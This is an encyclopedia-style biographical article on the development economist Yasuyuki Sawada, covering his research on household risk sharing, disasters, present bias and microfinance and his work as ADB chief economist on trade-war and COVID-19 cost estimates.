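# Yasuyuki Sawada, development economist and former chief economist of the Asian Development Bank

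## Education, university posts and the growth of his research

Yasuyuki Sawada (澤田康幸) is a Japanese development economist and a professor at the University of Tokyo. In much of his research, he studies how individual households in places such as rural Pakistan, the Philippines and Sri Lanka cope with risk, disaster and limited credit. From March 2017 to August 2021 he was chief economist of the Asian Development Bank (ADB) in Manila. The bank, founded in 1966 and owned by its member governments, lends to and advises poorer economies in Asia and the Pacific.

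Sawada, an economist of rural poverty, came to speak for the ADB on growth and technology largely because the chief economist's job requires it. The chief economist runs the Economic Research and Regional Cooperation Department (ERCD), which produces the bank's forecasts and research. Sawada was also the bank's chief spokesperson on economic and development trends, according to *Yasuyuki Sawada*, a profile by the research non-profit Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA). He had already studied whole economies, too. His English faculty page at the University of Tokyo, *SAWADA, Yasuyuki*, lists three research themes: the effects of disasters, the evaluation of policies in developing countries, and the mechanisms behind Asia's economic success.

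### Education and posts

Sawada earned a BA in economics at Keio University in 1990, an MA in economics at Osaka University in 1992 and an MA in international relations at the University of Tokyo in 1994. He then went to Stanford University, where he earned an MA in international development policy from the Food Research Institute in 1996 and a PhD in economics in 1999. RePEc Genealogy, an online record of who advised whom in economics, lists the development economist Marcel Fafchamps as his adviser. It also lists Sawada among the Stanford students of the econometrician Takeshi Amemiya. Users can edit both entries, so they are less reliable than a university record.

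He worked with development organisations well before he finished his doctorate. His curriculum vitae on *SAWADA Yasuyuki*, a page from Japan's aid agency, JICA, includes an internship at the International Food Policy Research Institute in 1996, a consultancy with the World Bank's research group in 1997 and a visiting fellowship at the Pakistan Institute of Development Economics in 1997–98. Several of his later papers on schooling used data from Pakistan.

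The University of Tokyo appointed him associate professor in its Graduate School of Arts and Sciences in October 1999. He moved to economics in 2002. Sawada's own site and a 2017 Waseda University speaker's profile give that year, and the University of Tokyo's Japanese page gives October 2002, but its English-language faculty page gives 2001. JICA lists him as starting in April 2002 and leaving his old department that October, so he may have held both posts for some months. He became a full professor in January 2012 and returned to the post in September 2021, after leaving the ADB.

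He still holds it, and in the 2025 academic year he taught development economics and computational economics at GraSPP, the university's school of public policy. He also directs the university's Center for Research and Education in Program Evaluation (CREPE), according to Devpolicy's *Yasuyuki Sawada*. CREPE studies whether public policies achieve their aims. CREPE's *Overview* justifies the center by arguing that an evaluator needs both technical skill and independence from the body that carries out the policy, and that results are unreliable if either is missing.

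### From national debts to village schools

The oldest article on his faculty page, *Are the Heavily Indebted Countries Solvent?* (1994), has no households in it. It concerns countries in Latin America and Asia with heavy foreign debts in the 1980s, and the question is whether they could in principle repay. Suppose a country owes D at the end of year t, pays interest at rate r, and runs a trade surplus S, meaning that it exports more than it imports. Then

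D(t) = (1 + r) × D(t − 1) − S(t)

Applying the same rule to each later year gives

D(t) = S(t+1)/(1+r) + S(t+2)/(1+r)² + … + S(t+n)/(1+r)ⁿ + D(t+n)/(1+r)ⁿ

The country is solvent if the last term shrinks to zero as n grows. Today's debt then equals the present value of all future surpluses. If the term does not shrink to zero, the country is repaying old loans with new ones forever.

Because the distant future is unknown, tests of this kind check whether the past path of debts and deficits would meet the condition if it continued. Economists had developed them for government budgets, and Sawada took a similar approach to debts between countries. "Solvent" is a rather strong word for what such a test can establish, because a country may fail on its past record and then change its policies, or pass and still default because lenders panic.

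By the end of the decade he had moved from studying national accounts to studying schools. In *Do Community-Managed Schools Work?*, Jimenez and Sawada (1999) evaluated EDUCO, a programme that El Salvador used to expand rural schooling quickly after its civil war. EDUCO let parents hire and fire teachers, in the hope that teachers who answered to parents would turn up more often and teach better.

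Jimenez and Sawada compared standardized test results and attendance in EDUCO schools with those in traditional schools, accounting for differences in pupils' backgrounds and in school and classroom resources. They concluded that community involvement had improved pupils' language skills and reduced their absences, and suggested that better attendance might raise achievement later.

The difficulty is that nobody had chosen the EDUCO schools at random. In simplified form, the comparison estimates

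score = a + b × EDUCO + c × background + u

where EDUCO is 1 for a child in an EDUCO school and 0 otherwise, b is the effect of interest, and u stands for everything the data leave out. If unusually determined parents were the ones who organised such schools, u would be higher there, and b would give the programme credit for the parents. If the government favoured the most deprived villages, the error would run the other way.

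They addressed this with an instrumental variable, which affects which school a child attends but has no other connection with the child's results. They used the proportions of EDUCO and traditional schools in each municipality. A child who lives where EDUCO schools are common is more likely to attend one, whatever the parents are like, and the method relies on that part of the variation. It works only if the local mix of schools has no separate link to achievement, which is doubtful. If the government had placed more EDUCO schools in the municipalities that the war had damaged most, the instrument would also have reflected the effects of the war.

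The study mattered well beyond El Salvador. Edwards and Loucel (2016) report in *The EDUCO Program, Impact Evaluations, and the Political Economy of Global Education* that technical teams from at least 18 countries went on to study EDUCO and that the World Bank promoted it. They reviewed the six impact studies behind the programme's reputation and judged that the claims of significant effects "were not warranted". They also object that the World Bank financed the reform, produced the evaluations and then used them to recommend the policy elsewhere. This complaint is fair by CREPE's later standard and is a reason to check the estimates, but it does not show that they are wrong. Edwards and Loucel themselves firmly oppose the market-minded school reforms that they say the bank always ends up recommending.

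Sawada returned to the question with Jimenez in a later paper, *Does community management help keep kids in schools?*, which used panel data, meaning data that record the same units more than once. They found that EDUCO encouraged pupils to continue their schooling, and attributed this largely to community participation. Repeated observations help account for differences between children, but they are not a substitute for choosing schools at random.

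### Surveys, trials and natural experiments

The basic tool of this kind of economics is the household survey. Interviewers visit a sample of families and ask what they earn, eat, own and owe, who is at school, and what has gone wrong since the last visit. When interviewers return to the same families, economists can distinguish households that are always poor from those that have had a bad year. Sawada and Lokshin (2001) used field surveys in 25 villages for *Household Schooling Decisions in Rural Pakistan*.

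In *Income Risks, Gender, and Human Capital Investment in a Developing Country* (2003), Sawada used repeated surveys from Pakistan and found that temporary poverty was a serious obstacle to schooling. Changes in income also affected daughters' schooling more than sons'. If one bad year can disrupt a girl's education, quick help may matter as much as long-term help. People can misremember when they answer surveys, and Sawada has also published on the size of these errors.

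A survey alone rarely establishes cause and effect, because families who join a programme tend to differ from those who do not. A randomized controlled trial avoids this problem by assigning the programme at random. With enough participants, the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured, so later differences between them can be attributed to the programme.

Sawada later studied a project in Burkina Faso that set up management committees, known as COGES, in primary schools. Each committee consisted of the head, teachers and members elected by the community, and it planned such things as school lunches and better toilets. Slides in Development Asia's *Do community managed schools facilitate social capital accumulation* (2014) describe COGES as a replication of EDUCO and a "weak form" of school-based management. This time Sawada and five colleagues used a large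 randomized trial. They measured cooperation with a public goods game, in which each player decides how much money to keep and how much to put into a pot that benefits everyone. Sawada's *Research* page reports that the committees significantly increased cooperation. The random assignment makes this firmer evidence than the El Salvador comparison, but it concerns cooperation among adults rather than children's reading.

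A trial can also separate rival explanations of the same behaviour. Sawada and three colleagues studied why people in Mongolia stayed out of a public pension scheme. Telling people about the scheme's extra financial benefits did not significantly raise participation. Telling them they could pay by mobile phone increased payments, as did sending experts from a foreign aid agency to the pension office. The researchers concluded that inconvenience and distrust kept people from participating.

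In 2022, Sawada and colleagues circulated *Still Biased?*, a paper on a selection problem that can remain in randomized trials in education. Such trials are also impossible for many questions, because researchers cannot randomly assign an earthquake or a banking crisis.

For these, economists look for a natural experiment, which is an event outside people's control that sorts them into comparable affected and unaffected groups. An earthquake, for example, may destroy one street and spare the next for reasons unrelated to the residents' character. A study of pupils after the Sichuan earthquake in China, listed on Sawada's *research by topic* page, used the schools' random assignment of pupils to classrooms. Pupils with a disabled classmate behaved more altruistically in experimental games, and the researchers think this was mainly because of empathy among children who had been through the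 same trauma. The weak point of any natural experiment is the assumption that the groups were comparable beforehand, which researchers have to justify case by case.

### Suicide prevention as public policy

Sawada also studied suicides in Japan, which exceeded 30,000 every year from 1998 to 2011. In a report to the health ministry for fiscal 2013, he accepted that depression is often the immediate cause, but argued that it often follows from unemployment, bankruptcy and liability for other people's loans, which governments can do something about. Public discussion had tended to treat these deaths as a private or purely medical matter.

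He developed the argument with the political scientists Michiko Ueda and Tetsuya Matsubayashi in a Japanese book, *Jisatsu no nai shakai e* ("Towards a society without suicide", 2013). According to a review by Sugio (2016), the book gives several reasons for the state to intervene to prevent suicide. A suicide harms other people, beginning with the family, who may face debts and stigma. Society loses the person and what they would have contributed. Market imperfections also distort people's incentives.

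The evidence comes mostly from comparisons between Japanese prefectures and between rich countries over time. *Economic Analysis of Suicide Prevention* (Sawada, Ueda and Matsubayashi, 2017), an English volume that brings the research together, reports that natural disasters and economic crises raise suicide rates and that policies favourable to the poor can lower them. It also evaluates prevention programmes, including public awareness campaigns. The findings on disasters are more secure than those on policy, because disasters come close to a natural experiment, while voters and politicians choose policies, often in response to the same economic conditions that affect suicide. The link with welfare policy is therefore plausible, but less certain than a trial would make it.

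The Japanese book won the 2013 Nikkei Prize for economics books, according to the catalogue of its publisher, Yuhikaku. The English volume came out four years later. Sawada's other main awards are the Masayoshi Ohira Memorial Prize (2007), the Jiro Enjoji Memorial Prize (2009), the Kiyoshi Kojima Prize of the Japan Society of International Economics (2010) and the Ishikawa Prize of the Japanese Economic Association (2011).

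He has continued to take on new subjects since then, partly because new kinds of data have become available. His publication list on IDEAS, an index of economics research, includes recent papers that use satellite counts of vehicles to gauge activity in Philippine cities and customs records to assess roads in the Mekong region. In another, he and three colleagues used Alibaba's food delivery records to follow small businesses through China's pandemic lockdowns. They found that chain stores, especially those with larger networks, fared better than others, and that complete lockdowns reduced the number of new businesses joining the platform.

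## Research on poverty, risk, disasters and microfinance

Many of Sawada's household studies examine how families keep their consumption from falling when they suddenly lose income or property. A family may claim on insurance, borrow, spend its savings, or get help from relatives, neighbours or the state. Sawada has tried to find out how well these work, and for whom.

### Testing for full risk sharing

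Economists judge such arrangements against an ideal called full risk sharing, in which a household's consumption changes only with that of its community, not with its own losses. Loans, gifts and public aid can achieve this in a village without an insurance company.

The test for it comes from a simple model. Suppose that everyone in a community is equally patient and equally averse to risk. An efficient arrangement moves resources around until marginal utility, the value of a little more consumption, changes in the same proportion for everyone. For his study of Kobe, Sawada used the utility function u(c) = −(1/α)e^(−αc), whose marginal utility is e^(−αc). Equal proportional changes in marginal utility then mean equal changes in consumption:

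Δc(i) = average Δc in the community

Household i's own bad luck does not appear in the equation. Researchers therefore estimate

Δc(i) = a + γ × Δy(i) + e(i)

where Δy(i) is the change in the household's own income, a is the change common to the whole community and e(i) is everything else. Full risk sharing predicts that γ is zero.

In an invented example, two households, A and B, each earn and consume 100 a month. A flood cuts A's income to 60 and leaves B's unchanged. If they share fully, each consumes 80. Both consume 20 less even though only A's income fell, so γ is 0. If they share nothing and have no savings or credit, A's consumption falls by 40 and B's stays the same, so γ is 1. If B gives A 10, A consumes 70 and B consumes 90. Their consumption changes differ by 20 and their income changes differ by 40, so γ is 0.5.

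A community can pass this test and still be in serious trouble. If the flood had cut both incomes to 60, both households would have consumed 60, however generous they were. Neighbours can insure each other only against losses they do not all suffer at once, so it is hard for them to insure each other against disasters.

When sharing fails, a household can still try to borrow. It faces a liquidity constraint if it cannot borrow as much as it wants at the going interest rate. In *Human Capital Investments in Pakistan*, Sawada (1997) took the harm bad years do to schooling as a sign of imperfect credit markets, since parents with good access to credit could have borrowed to get through them. A household can also protect itself in advance through precautionary saving, which is extra saving because future income is uncertain.

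### The Kobe earthquake

The earthquake that struck Kobe on 17 January 1995 killed more than 6,400 people and caused housing losses of more than $60 billion. Earthquake insurance covered only 3% of property in Hyogo, the surrounding prefecture, compared with 16% in the Tokyo area. Few people there seem to have expected a large earthquake, so the Kobe earthquake was a good natural experiment.

*Are People Insured Against Natural Disasters?* (Sawada and Shimizutani, 2005) used a survey that the prefecture carried out in October 1996. It covered 1,589 women over 30 in six badly hit areas. Local governments had inspected houses and certified the damage, so the answers about housing damage were probably fairly accurate.

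The data on consumption were much cruder. The survey recorded whether a household's consumption had changed, and 62.7% of respondents said it had, but not whether it had risen or fallen. Sawada and Shimizutani therefore tested whether a household's own losses affected the probability of a change. They found that losses did, and overwhelmingly rejected full risk sharing. This is good evidence that sharing was incomplete, but it cannot show how far living standards fell, because a family that spent more to replace broken furniture counts the same as one that ate less.

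Households in the survey also reported how they had paid for the extra expenses caused by the earthquake. More than half of those that gave a usable answer relied mainly on savings, and about a quarter changed what they bought. Roughly 12% relied on transfers and 10% on loans. Households used savings to cover minor damage to possessions and borrowed to deal with damage to their houses. Homeowners found it easier to borrow, presumably because they had collateral. Transfers did little for households in which several generations lived together, since the earthquake had hit all of their members.

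In *How Do People Cope with Natural Disasters?*, Sawada and Shimizutani (2008) examined which households could borrow after the 1995 Kobe earthquake. Households that had ample collateral and no binding liquidity constraint before the earthquake maintained their consumption by borrowing, while those already constrained could not borrow to cover their losses. Both groups relied on private transfers, depending on how much damage they had suffered.

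Credit mostly protected people who already had access to it. In the 2005 draft, Sawada and Shimizutani preferred subsidised loans to direct transfers because they worried about moral hazard. People who expect the government to pay for their losses may take more risks, for instance by neglecting to strengthen their houses. But a subsidised loan that requires collateral would not reach the households that could not borrow. Direct transfers after Kobe came to only $1,000–1,500 for each household that had lost its home, which is hardly enough to discourage anyone from strengthening a house.

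The survey also missed people who had left the area, and another survey found that these people had suffered more housing damage on average. Sawada and Shimizutani therefore think their results understate the harm. *The long-run socio-economic consequences of a large disaster* (2015), which Sawada wrote with three co-authors, provides some evidence of lasting harm to Kobe as a whole. They used three decades of data on 1,719 Japanese cities, towns and wards to estimate how Kobe would have fared without the earthquake. Average income in the city stayed below that estimate for over fifteen years, while surrounding areas saw some lasting gains.

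### Saving in Pakistan and sharing in Vietnam

Households in rural Pakistan have much less access to formal credit than those in Kobe, so their own savings matter more. Economists measure the strength of the precautionary motive with a number called prudence. In the method of the economist Karen Dynan, which Sawada and Jeong-Joon Lee adapted, the basic relation is

expected consumption growth = a + (p/2) × expected squared consumption growth

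where p is prudence and the squared term measures uncertainty. A prudent household that faces an uncertain future holds back now, so its consumption tends to grow later. The trouble is that a household that cannot borrow also consumes less now than it would like, and its consumption also tends to grow later. A researcher who ignores liquidity constraints may therefore get prudence wrong.

*Precautionary saving under liquidity constraints* (Lee and Sawada, 2010) added liquidity constraints to a model of precautionary saving and estimated it with repeated surveys of Pakistani households. It found substantial precautionary saving, and significantly higher prudence among households that faced a liquidity constraint. In a companion paper, *The Degree of Precautionary Saving* (2006), Lee and Sawada argued that earlier studies had underestimated prudence by leaving out these constraints, which would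 explain much of why the estimates had seemed too low.

The 2005 draft of *Precautionary Saving under Liquidity Constraints* cites the Pakistani results as support for the view that helping the poor to save may often matter more than finding better ways to lend to them. This does not obviously follow. If people save so cautiously because they cannot borrow, better lending would address the cause. Safe savings accounts would make that caution less of a burden, but families would still have to spend less in good years to build up a reserve.

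Sawada's work in Vietnam also raised a doubt about the risk-sharing test itself. Farming families eat part of what they grow, so in a good year their consumption rises with their income, even if the village shares everything it buys and sells. The standard test would treat this as a failure to share risk.

Sawada, Kotera and Nakata (2011), in *Self-Production, Friction, and Risk Sharing against Disasters*, therefore added home-grown food to the equation:

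Δln c = a + b × Δln h + γ × Δln y + e

Here c is total consumption, h is consumption of home-grown food and y is income. They used an early 2008 survey of 2,018 households in four provinces, chosen so that one had suffered avian flu, one floods, one both and one neither. Because income can change for reasons that also affect consumption, they used disasters, household size and assets as instrumental variables to predict the changes in income and in consumption of home-grown food.

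Among households in the same commune, a small local district, the version with the most detailed disaster data gave a γ of 0.96 when home-grown food was left out and 0.17 when it was included. The lower figure means that a 10% fall in income went with a fall in consumption of about 1.7%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Within whole provinces, however, the estimate was 0.41, and full risk sharing was rejected. Families seem to share risks with people nearby but not across a province, which leaves them exposed when a flood covers the whole commune.

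The published version, *Self-Production, Friction, and Risk Sharing against Disasters* by Sawada, Nakata and Kotera (2017), keeps the conclusion that the data do not reject full risk sharing within communes. This does not show that communes share risk fully. The draft's estimate of γ was 0.17 with a standard error of 0.145, so the data are also compatible with a value above 0.4. The estimate is probably imprecise because a disaster often hits most of a commune, and comparing households within communes removes the losses they share. The evidence better supports the claim that earlier studies overstated the failure of risk sharing than the claim that Vietnamese communes share risk fully.

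Credit constraints also mattered, affecting 30% or 41% of the households depending on the definition. Among constrained households alone, the researchers rejected full sharing in two of the four versions of the test that included home-grown food and used disasters as instruments. To examine whether sharing breaks down because lucky households refuse to help, they compared communes that reported burglary or disunity with the rest and found no significant difference. In his review *Disasters, Household Decisions, and Insurance Mechanisms*, Sawada (2017) reported that Vietnamese households coped with disasters especially through credit and by finding work.

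The 2011 draft ends with a warning that industrialisation may weaken the protection that home-grown food provides, and a suggestion that farmers may need formal insurance. Index insurance, one option, pays out when a measure such as rainfall crosses a threshold, whatever the individual farmer has lost. In a 2023 study of factories and Thailand's 2011 floods, Sawada and three colleagues found two problems with ordinary disaster insurance. These were adverse selection, meaning that those at greater risk were more likely to buy it, and moral hazard in how hard insured factories worked to recover. Index insurance reduces both problems, but a farmer can lose a crop and receive nothing if the rain gauge records normal rainfall.

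### Do disasters make people more impatient?

Economists usually assume that a household's preferences stay the same when its circumstances change. Sawada's later work questions this. It concerns present bias, which means giving extra weight to rewards available now, beyond ordinary impatience. In the usual model, a person who chooses between money today and money k days from now compares

u(x today) with β × δ^k × u(x in k days)

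The number δ measures ordinary impatience, which applies to every day of waiting. β applies only when one of the options is available today, and a β below 1 means present bias. If β is 0.9 and we ignore ordinary impatience, a small payment next month is worth about 10% less than the same payment today, but delaying it from next month to the month after doesn't reduce its value further.

Kuroishi and Sawada (2019), in *On the Stability of Preferences*, a draft of an article published in 2024, measured β after the March 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Iwanuma, a city in northern Japan where 180 people died, and after an August 2012 flood in a farming area south of Manila. In Iwanuma they invited older residents who lived along the edge of the area the tsunami had reached, since nobody could have known beforehand where the water would stop. Of 346 people invited, 186 took part in 2014, and 179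 took part in a second round in 2017. The Philippine experiments had 158 farmers in 2014 and 141 in 2018.

Each participant made 24 decisions about how to divide real money between an earlier and a later payment, with interest for waiting. The earlier payment came the same day in some decisions and five or nine weeks later in others. Someone who is merely impatient takes more of the early money in both cases, while someone with present bias does so mainly when it comes the same day.

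In 2014, β was 1.06 among Iwanuma residents whose houses were undamaged and 0.94 among those whose houses had totally or almost collapsed. In 2017 the figures were 1.05 and 0.89, so the gap had not closed six years after the disaster. A different kind of experiment in 2017 found a smaller gap, with β at 1.02 and 0.93 for the same two groups. In the Philippines, β was also lower for farmers affected by the flood, although the difference was significant at the lenient 10% level in only four of six comparisons.

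People short of cash might also take the early money because they need it, which would reflect a liquidity constraint and not a change in preferences. Kuroishi and Sawada doubt that this explains the Japanese results, because no respondent in the Iwanuma survey reported frequently lacking money for food. In the Philippines, 54% of participants said they had been unable to borrow when they needed to after the flood, but β was still lower among the flood's victims when the researchers allowed for this. Kuroishi and Sawada favour an emotional explanation. People with damaged houses in Iwanuma more often felt desperate or hopeless, and farmers affected by the flood more often thought they would die sooner.

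Other studies have found similar effects. *Disasters Aggravate Present Bias Causing Depression* (Sawada, Iwasaki and Ashida, 2018) linked damage to present bias in Iwanuma and in Futaba, a town whose residents had to leave after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Tokyo Medical and Dental University's *Living for Today* (2021) describes a study, co-authored by Sawada, in which children who had lost their homes in 2011 were more inclined to choose short-term rewards. An independent experiment, *Victims' Time Discounting 2.5 Years after the Wenchuan Earthquake*, found a stronger preference for immediate gains among survivors in China, but it had few participants.

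The wider literature is less consistent. Kuroishi and Sawada acknowledge that one earlier study found the 2004 tsunami made people in Sri Lanka more patient, and that researchers disagree about whether disasters make people more or less willing to take risks. Some changes also fade, as Castillo and Hernandez found in *Persistence of individual and social preferences in rural settings*. They interviewed the heads of 1,262 farming households four times between 2019 and 2022 and found that the pandemic changed respondents' risk tolerance for about two years.

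In a 2025 paper in *Communications Psychology*, Sawada, the epidemiologist Ichiro Kawachi and colleagues studied the health of 337 people in Iwanuma and 187 flood survivors in the Philippines. According to Harvard Gazette's *After the disaster, living for today* (2026), the share of people who were overweight or obese rose from 25% to 35% among those who had lost their homes in Iwanuma, and stayed about level among those who had not. Drinking and smoking increased among people whose homes were badly damaged. The Philippine survivors had worse diets and more high blood pressure. Present bias also increased with the extent of housing damage. The researchers think this explains the unhealthy behaviour, because eating well and exercising take effort now but bring benefits later.

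This last step is less certain than the others, because losing a home can also bring grief, a move to temporary housing and the loss of a kitchen or garden, any of which could lead to weight gain without a change in β. The results on risk are also unsettled. The 2019 draft reported that disaster victims became less averse to risk, but Kawachi told the Harvard Gazette that risk tolerance had not changed with housing damage.

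Comparing exposed with unexposed people is fair only if it was random whose houses flooded, and Kuroishi and Sawada found no systematic link between damage and households' characteristics before the disaster. But nobody had measured the participants' β before the tsunami, so they could not observe any individual's preferences change. Neighbours whose houses stayed dry had also lived through the earthquake, so the comparison misses any effect the earthquake had on everyone. Beine, Charness and colleagues (2020), in *Shaking Things Up*, did have measurements from before a disaster, because two earthquakes struck Tirana while they were running experiments there, and they found clear effects on preferences.

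If Sawada is right about preferences, his earlier tests of risk sharing also need careful interpretation, because the standard test assumes that everyone is equally patient. If a disaster makes its victims less patient than their neighbours, the two groups' consumption may follow different paths even when the community shares risk fully, and the test could wrongly reject full sharing.

### Competing lenders and coaching for the very poor

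Microfinance, which provides small loans and other financial services to people ordinary banks do not serve, is the most direct attempt to relax liquidity constraints. Bangladesh has so many microfinance lenders that critics worry people will borrow too much. A borrower in difficulty can repay one lender with a loan from another, and the debts may grow for some time before anyone notices.

Mahmud, Sawada and Tanaka's *Microfinance Competition and Multiple Borrowing* (2022) used data that followed the same Bangladeshi households as the number of lenders rose sharply. More households borrowed, and more of them borrowed from several lenders at once. The total value of household assets also rose significantly, especially agricultural equipment. A relatively small fraction of households borrowed to repay earlier loans.

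This is fairly reassuring about the typical borrower, since people who buy farm equipment are investing and not just rolling over debts. But average assets can rise while a few families are in serious trouble, and a household with more equipment may also owe more. Lenders may have expanded fastest in places that were already growing, in which case some of the increase in assets would have happened anyway. A family may also spend a new loan on seed and use the cash it saved to repay an old loan, without thinking of this as borrowing to repay.

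Loans are often a poor fit for the very poorest, who may have no business to invest in and no money to spare for repayments. Some programmes instead give them a productive asset, such as livestock, and coach them in making a living from it. Sawada has worked on a trial of this approach in the Philippines with Emily Beam, Dean Karlan and others. A 2025 working paper by Beam and colleagues (NBER Working Paper 34309) compares group with individual coaching in programmes in Uganda, the Philippines and Bangladesh. Visiting households one at a time takes far more staff time than meeting them together, so group coaching could be the better choice even if it helped each family somewhat less, provided that the time saved allowed a programme to reach enough additional families.

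## Chief economist of the Asian Development Bank, 2017 to 2021

The ADB named Sawada chief economist in November 2016. He was the first Japanese economist in the post since the bank's founding fifty years earlier, The Japan Times reported, although every president had been Japanese. According to the Daily Mirror (2016), he had to complete formalities at the University of Tokyo before starting. He took office in March 2017. A few event pages, such as the World Bank's *Dr. Yasuyuki Sawada*, give 2016 as his start date, presumably because the appointment was announced that year.

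He left in August 2021. His successor was Albert Park, an economist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). Park has written papers with Sawada, including the one on pupils after the Sichuan earthquake. The bank's announcement, reprinted in HKUST's *Prof. Albert Park was appointed as Chief Economist of ADB* (2021), gave 15 December 2021 as Park's first day.

### The job and the department

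Sawada set out his job description in *アジア開発銀行（ADB）チーフエコノミストとしての4年間* ("Four years as ADB chief economist"), the slides for a December 2021 lecture. He had to run ERCD, speak for the bank, promote research on the region, and keep the bank's board and senior management informed about new policy problems. He reported to the vice-president for knowledge management.

ERCD's macroeconomists wrote the *Asian Development Outlook*, the bank's yearly forecast, which included a long chapter on one policy question. Another division checked the economic case for the bank's projects and evaluated their effects. The regional cooperation division produced a report on Asian economic integration, and a small finance team helped governments in East and Southeast Asia develop their bond markets. The statisticians published the *Key Indicators* database and tested new data sources. Sawada's office ran the bank's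 journal and working papers, and assessed whether governments could sustain their debts.

Large teams wrote these reports, and the bank published them in its own name. Sawada was responsible for those issued during his term, but they are not his research in the way that his papers on Kobe or Pakistan are. His slides also feature an estimate that the bank published just before he arrived. In *Meeting Asia's Infrastructure Needs*, released on 28 February 2017, the ADB estimated that developing Asia, its name for its developing member economies, needs to invest $1.7 trillion a year in infrastructure until 2030.

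He continued his own research while at the bank. Before taking office he said he wanted to connect research with the people who deliver aid, according to JICA's *Visiting Fellow Yasuyuki Sawada Talks about Changes in and Issues of Development* (2017). He also warned that field experiments are hard to use on large infrastructure projects. With Myoung-jae Lee and Akiko Terada-Hagiwara, he tried another approach to study the Nanpu Bridge in Shanghai, which opened in 1991 and linked the old city to Pudong, across the river.

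They compared satellite images of the two sides before and after the bridge opened. The standard technique, difference-in-differences, compares a place that gains something with a place that never has it. The researchers called their method "DD in reverse" because they compared Pudong, which gained access to the old city's advantages, with the old city, which had them all along. The slides give annual growth of 5.2% to 23% within 10 km. That is a very wide range, and the Chinese government had also made Pudong a special development zone in 1990, so it is hard to credit the bridge alone. The ADB had been the bridge's main lender and employed two of the three researchers, the kind of arrangement that critics of the EDUCO evaluations objected to.

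### The trade conflict between the United States and China

From 2018 the United States and China raised tariffs on each other's goods, and governments elsewhere in Asia wanted to know how the tariffs would affect them. ERCD's staff had a good tool for studying this in the ADB's input–output table, which recorded what each industry bought from and sold to every other, across 35 sectors in 62 economies.

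If x is the list of outputs of every industry in every country, f is final demand and A holds the inputs that each industry needs per dollar of output, then

x = Ax + f, and so x = (I − A)⁻¹ f

where I is the identity matrix. A tariff that reduces final demand by Δf therefore reduces output by (I − A)⁻¹ Δf, which includes the lost sales of suppliers and of their suppliers. Multiplying each industry's lost output by its share of value added gives the loss of GDP. Abiad, Baris and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Trade Conflict on Developing Asia*, estimated these direct and indirect losses and then allowed buyers to switch to producers in other countries.

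An invented example shows why some countries gain. American shops cancel an order for $100 of Chinese laptops, which contain $60 of Chinese work and $40 of Korean parts. They order $80 of laptops from Viet Nam instead, buying fewer because these cost more. Of that $80, 30% pays for Vietnamese work, 30% for Chinese parts and 40% for Korean parts. Viet Nam therefore gains $24, while China loses $60 but gets $24 back, and Korea loses $40 but gets $32 back. Together the three countries are $20 worse off.

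The best-known figures come from the worse-case scenario in the Asian Development Bank's *Asian Development Outlook 2019 Update* (2019). The scenario assumed 30% tariffs on all goods traded between China and the United States, and a trade war in cars and car parts. Ng (2021) describes an earlier version with 25% tariffs. The *2019 Update* put the medium-term effect on GDP at −1.25% for China, −0.27% for the United States, and −0.67% for developing Asia as a whole, but +2.31% for Viet Nam, +0.59% for Malaysia and +0.30% for Thailand.

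Viet Nam's gain was larger than China's loss as a percentage of its economy, but much smaller in dollars. China's economy was more than fifty times as large, so 1.25% of it was about $180 billion, while 2.31% of Viet Nam's was about $6 billion. The model also left out some of the damage. Sawada's slides include a separate analysis in which uncertainty about trade policy reduces investment, and firms in Viet Nam also postpone building factories when they cannot predict next year's tariffs.

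US imports were already shifting from China to the rest of developing Asia when the 2019 Update appeared. In the first half of 2019, US imports from China were 12.4% lower than a year earlier, while those from Viet Nam were 33.4% higher and those from the rest of developing Asia 9.7% higher. The shift continued, with imports from China falling from about $540 billion in 2018 to about $440 billion in 2024 and those from Viet Nam rising from about $49 billion to about $137 billion, according to US Census Bureau figures.

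So the ADB was right about the direction of the effect and about who would gain most. The size of the effect is harder to judge, since companies had been moving factories to Viet Nam for years before the tariffs, and the pandemic changed what Americans bought. Some of the new Vietnamese exports also depend on Chinese parts and investment, as in the laptop example. Still, the region as a whole became somewhat less dependent on China. Hugot (2023) found that China's exports of inputs to the rest of developing Asia grew by 45% between 2016 and 2019, while Japan's grew by 57% and those of the United States by 143%.

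These gains depend on the tariffs applying to one supplier but not its rivals. In April 2025 the United States announced "reciprocal" tariffs on nearly all its trading partners, including a very high one on Viet Nam. Starr (2025), in *Tariff retaliation reduces growth across all economies*, reported new ADB simulations in which growth would fall in every economy, including by 0.4 percentage points in China that year.

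### Three estimates of the cost of the pandemic

In 2020 the ADB published three estimates of what COVID-19 would cost the world economy within ten weeks.

| Released | Known cases | Estimated global loss | Share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 86,000, of which 93% in China | $77–347 billion | 0.1–0.4% |
| 3 April | 500,000, of which half in Europe | $2.0–4.1 trillion | 2.3–4.8% |
| 15 May | More than 4.4 million | $5.8–8.8 trillion | 6.4–9.7% |

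The estimated loss rose from March to April because the outbreak had spread to Europe and the United States. In early March it was still mostly in China, which accounted for about two-thirds of the estimated loss. Sawada said that even the new figure might be too low, because it excluded possible financial crises and long-term damage to health care and education, DW reported.

The estimate increased from April to May, when the economists changed both their model and their assumptions. The April estimate used the input–output table, in which a fall in spending spreads through fixed links between industries. If restaurants buy half as much food, farmers don't change their prices or look for other customers. The May estimate used the Global Trade Analysis Project (GTAP) model, in which households and firms respond to prices and to what they can afford. The May estimate also added the cost of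 disrupted supply chains.

An internal briefing for the bank's president, *GTAP Analysis on the Potential Economic Impact of COVID-19* (Asian Development Bank, 15 April 2020), helps to separate the two changes. ERCD's staff put shocks much like those of the April estimate into the new model and got a result of $2.5–4.9 trillion, only moderately higher than before. Higher trade costs alone accounted for $330 billion of the lower figure.

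Most of the jump must therefore have come from harsher assumptions. The Asian Development Bank's *An Updated Assessment of the Economic Impact of COVID-19* (2020) sets them out in an appendix. In April, the milder scenario cut consumption growth by 2 percentage points in affected economies outside China. In May, it cut consumption growth by 8.1 points in the United States and 7.1 in the European Union. The cut to investment growth in the European Union rose from 2 points to 10, and the number of affected economies outside China rose from 38 to 95. On 27 May the economists used the input–output table again and estimated $6–9 trillion, which also suggests that the choice of model made little difference.

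In January 2020 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected world output to grow by 3.3% that year, but it later recorded a fall of about 3%. The shortfall was roughly 6% of world GDP, or about $5.5 trillion, just below the bottom of the May range.

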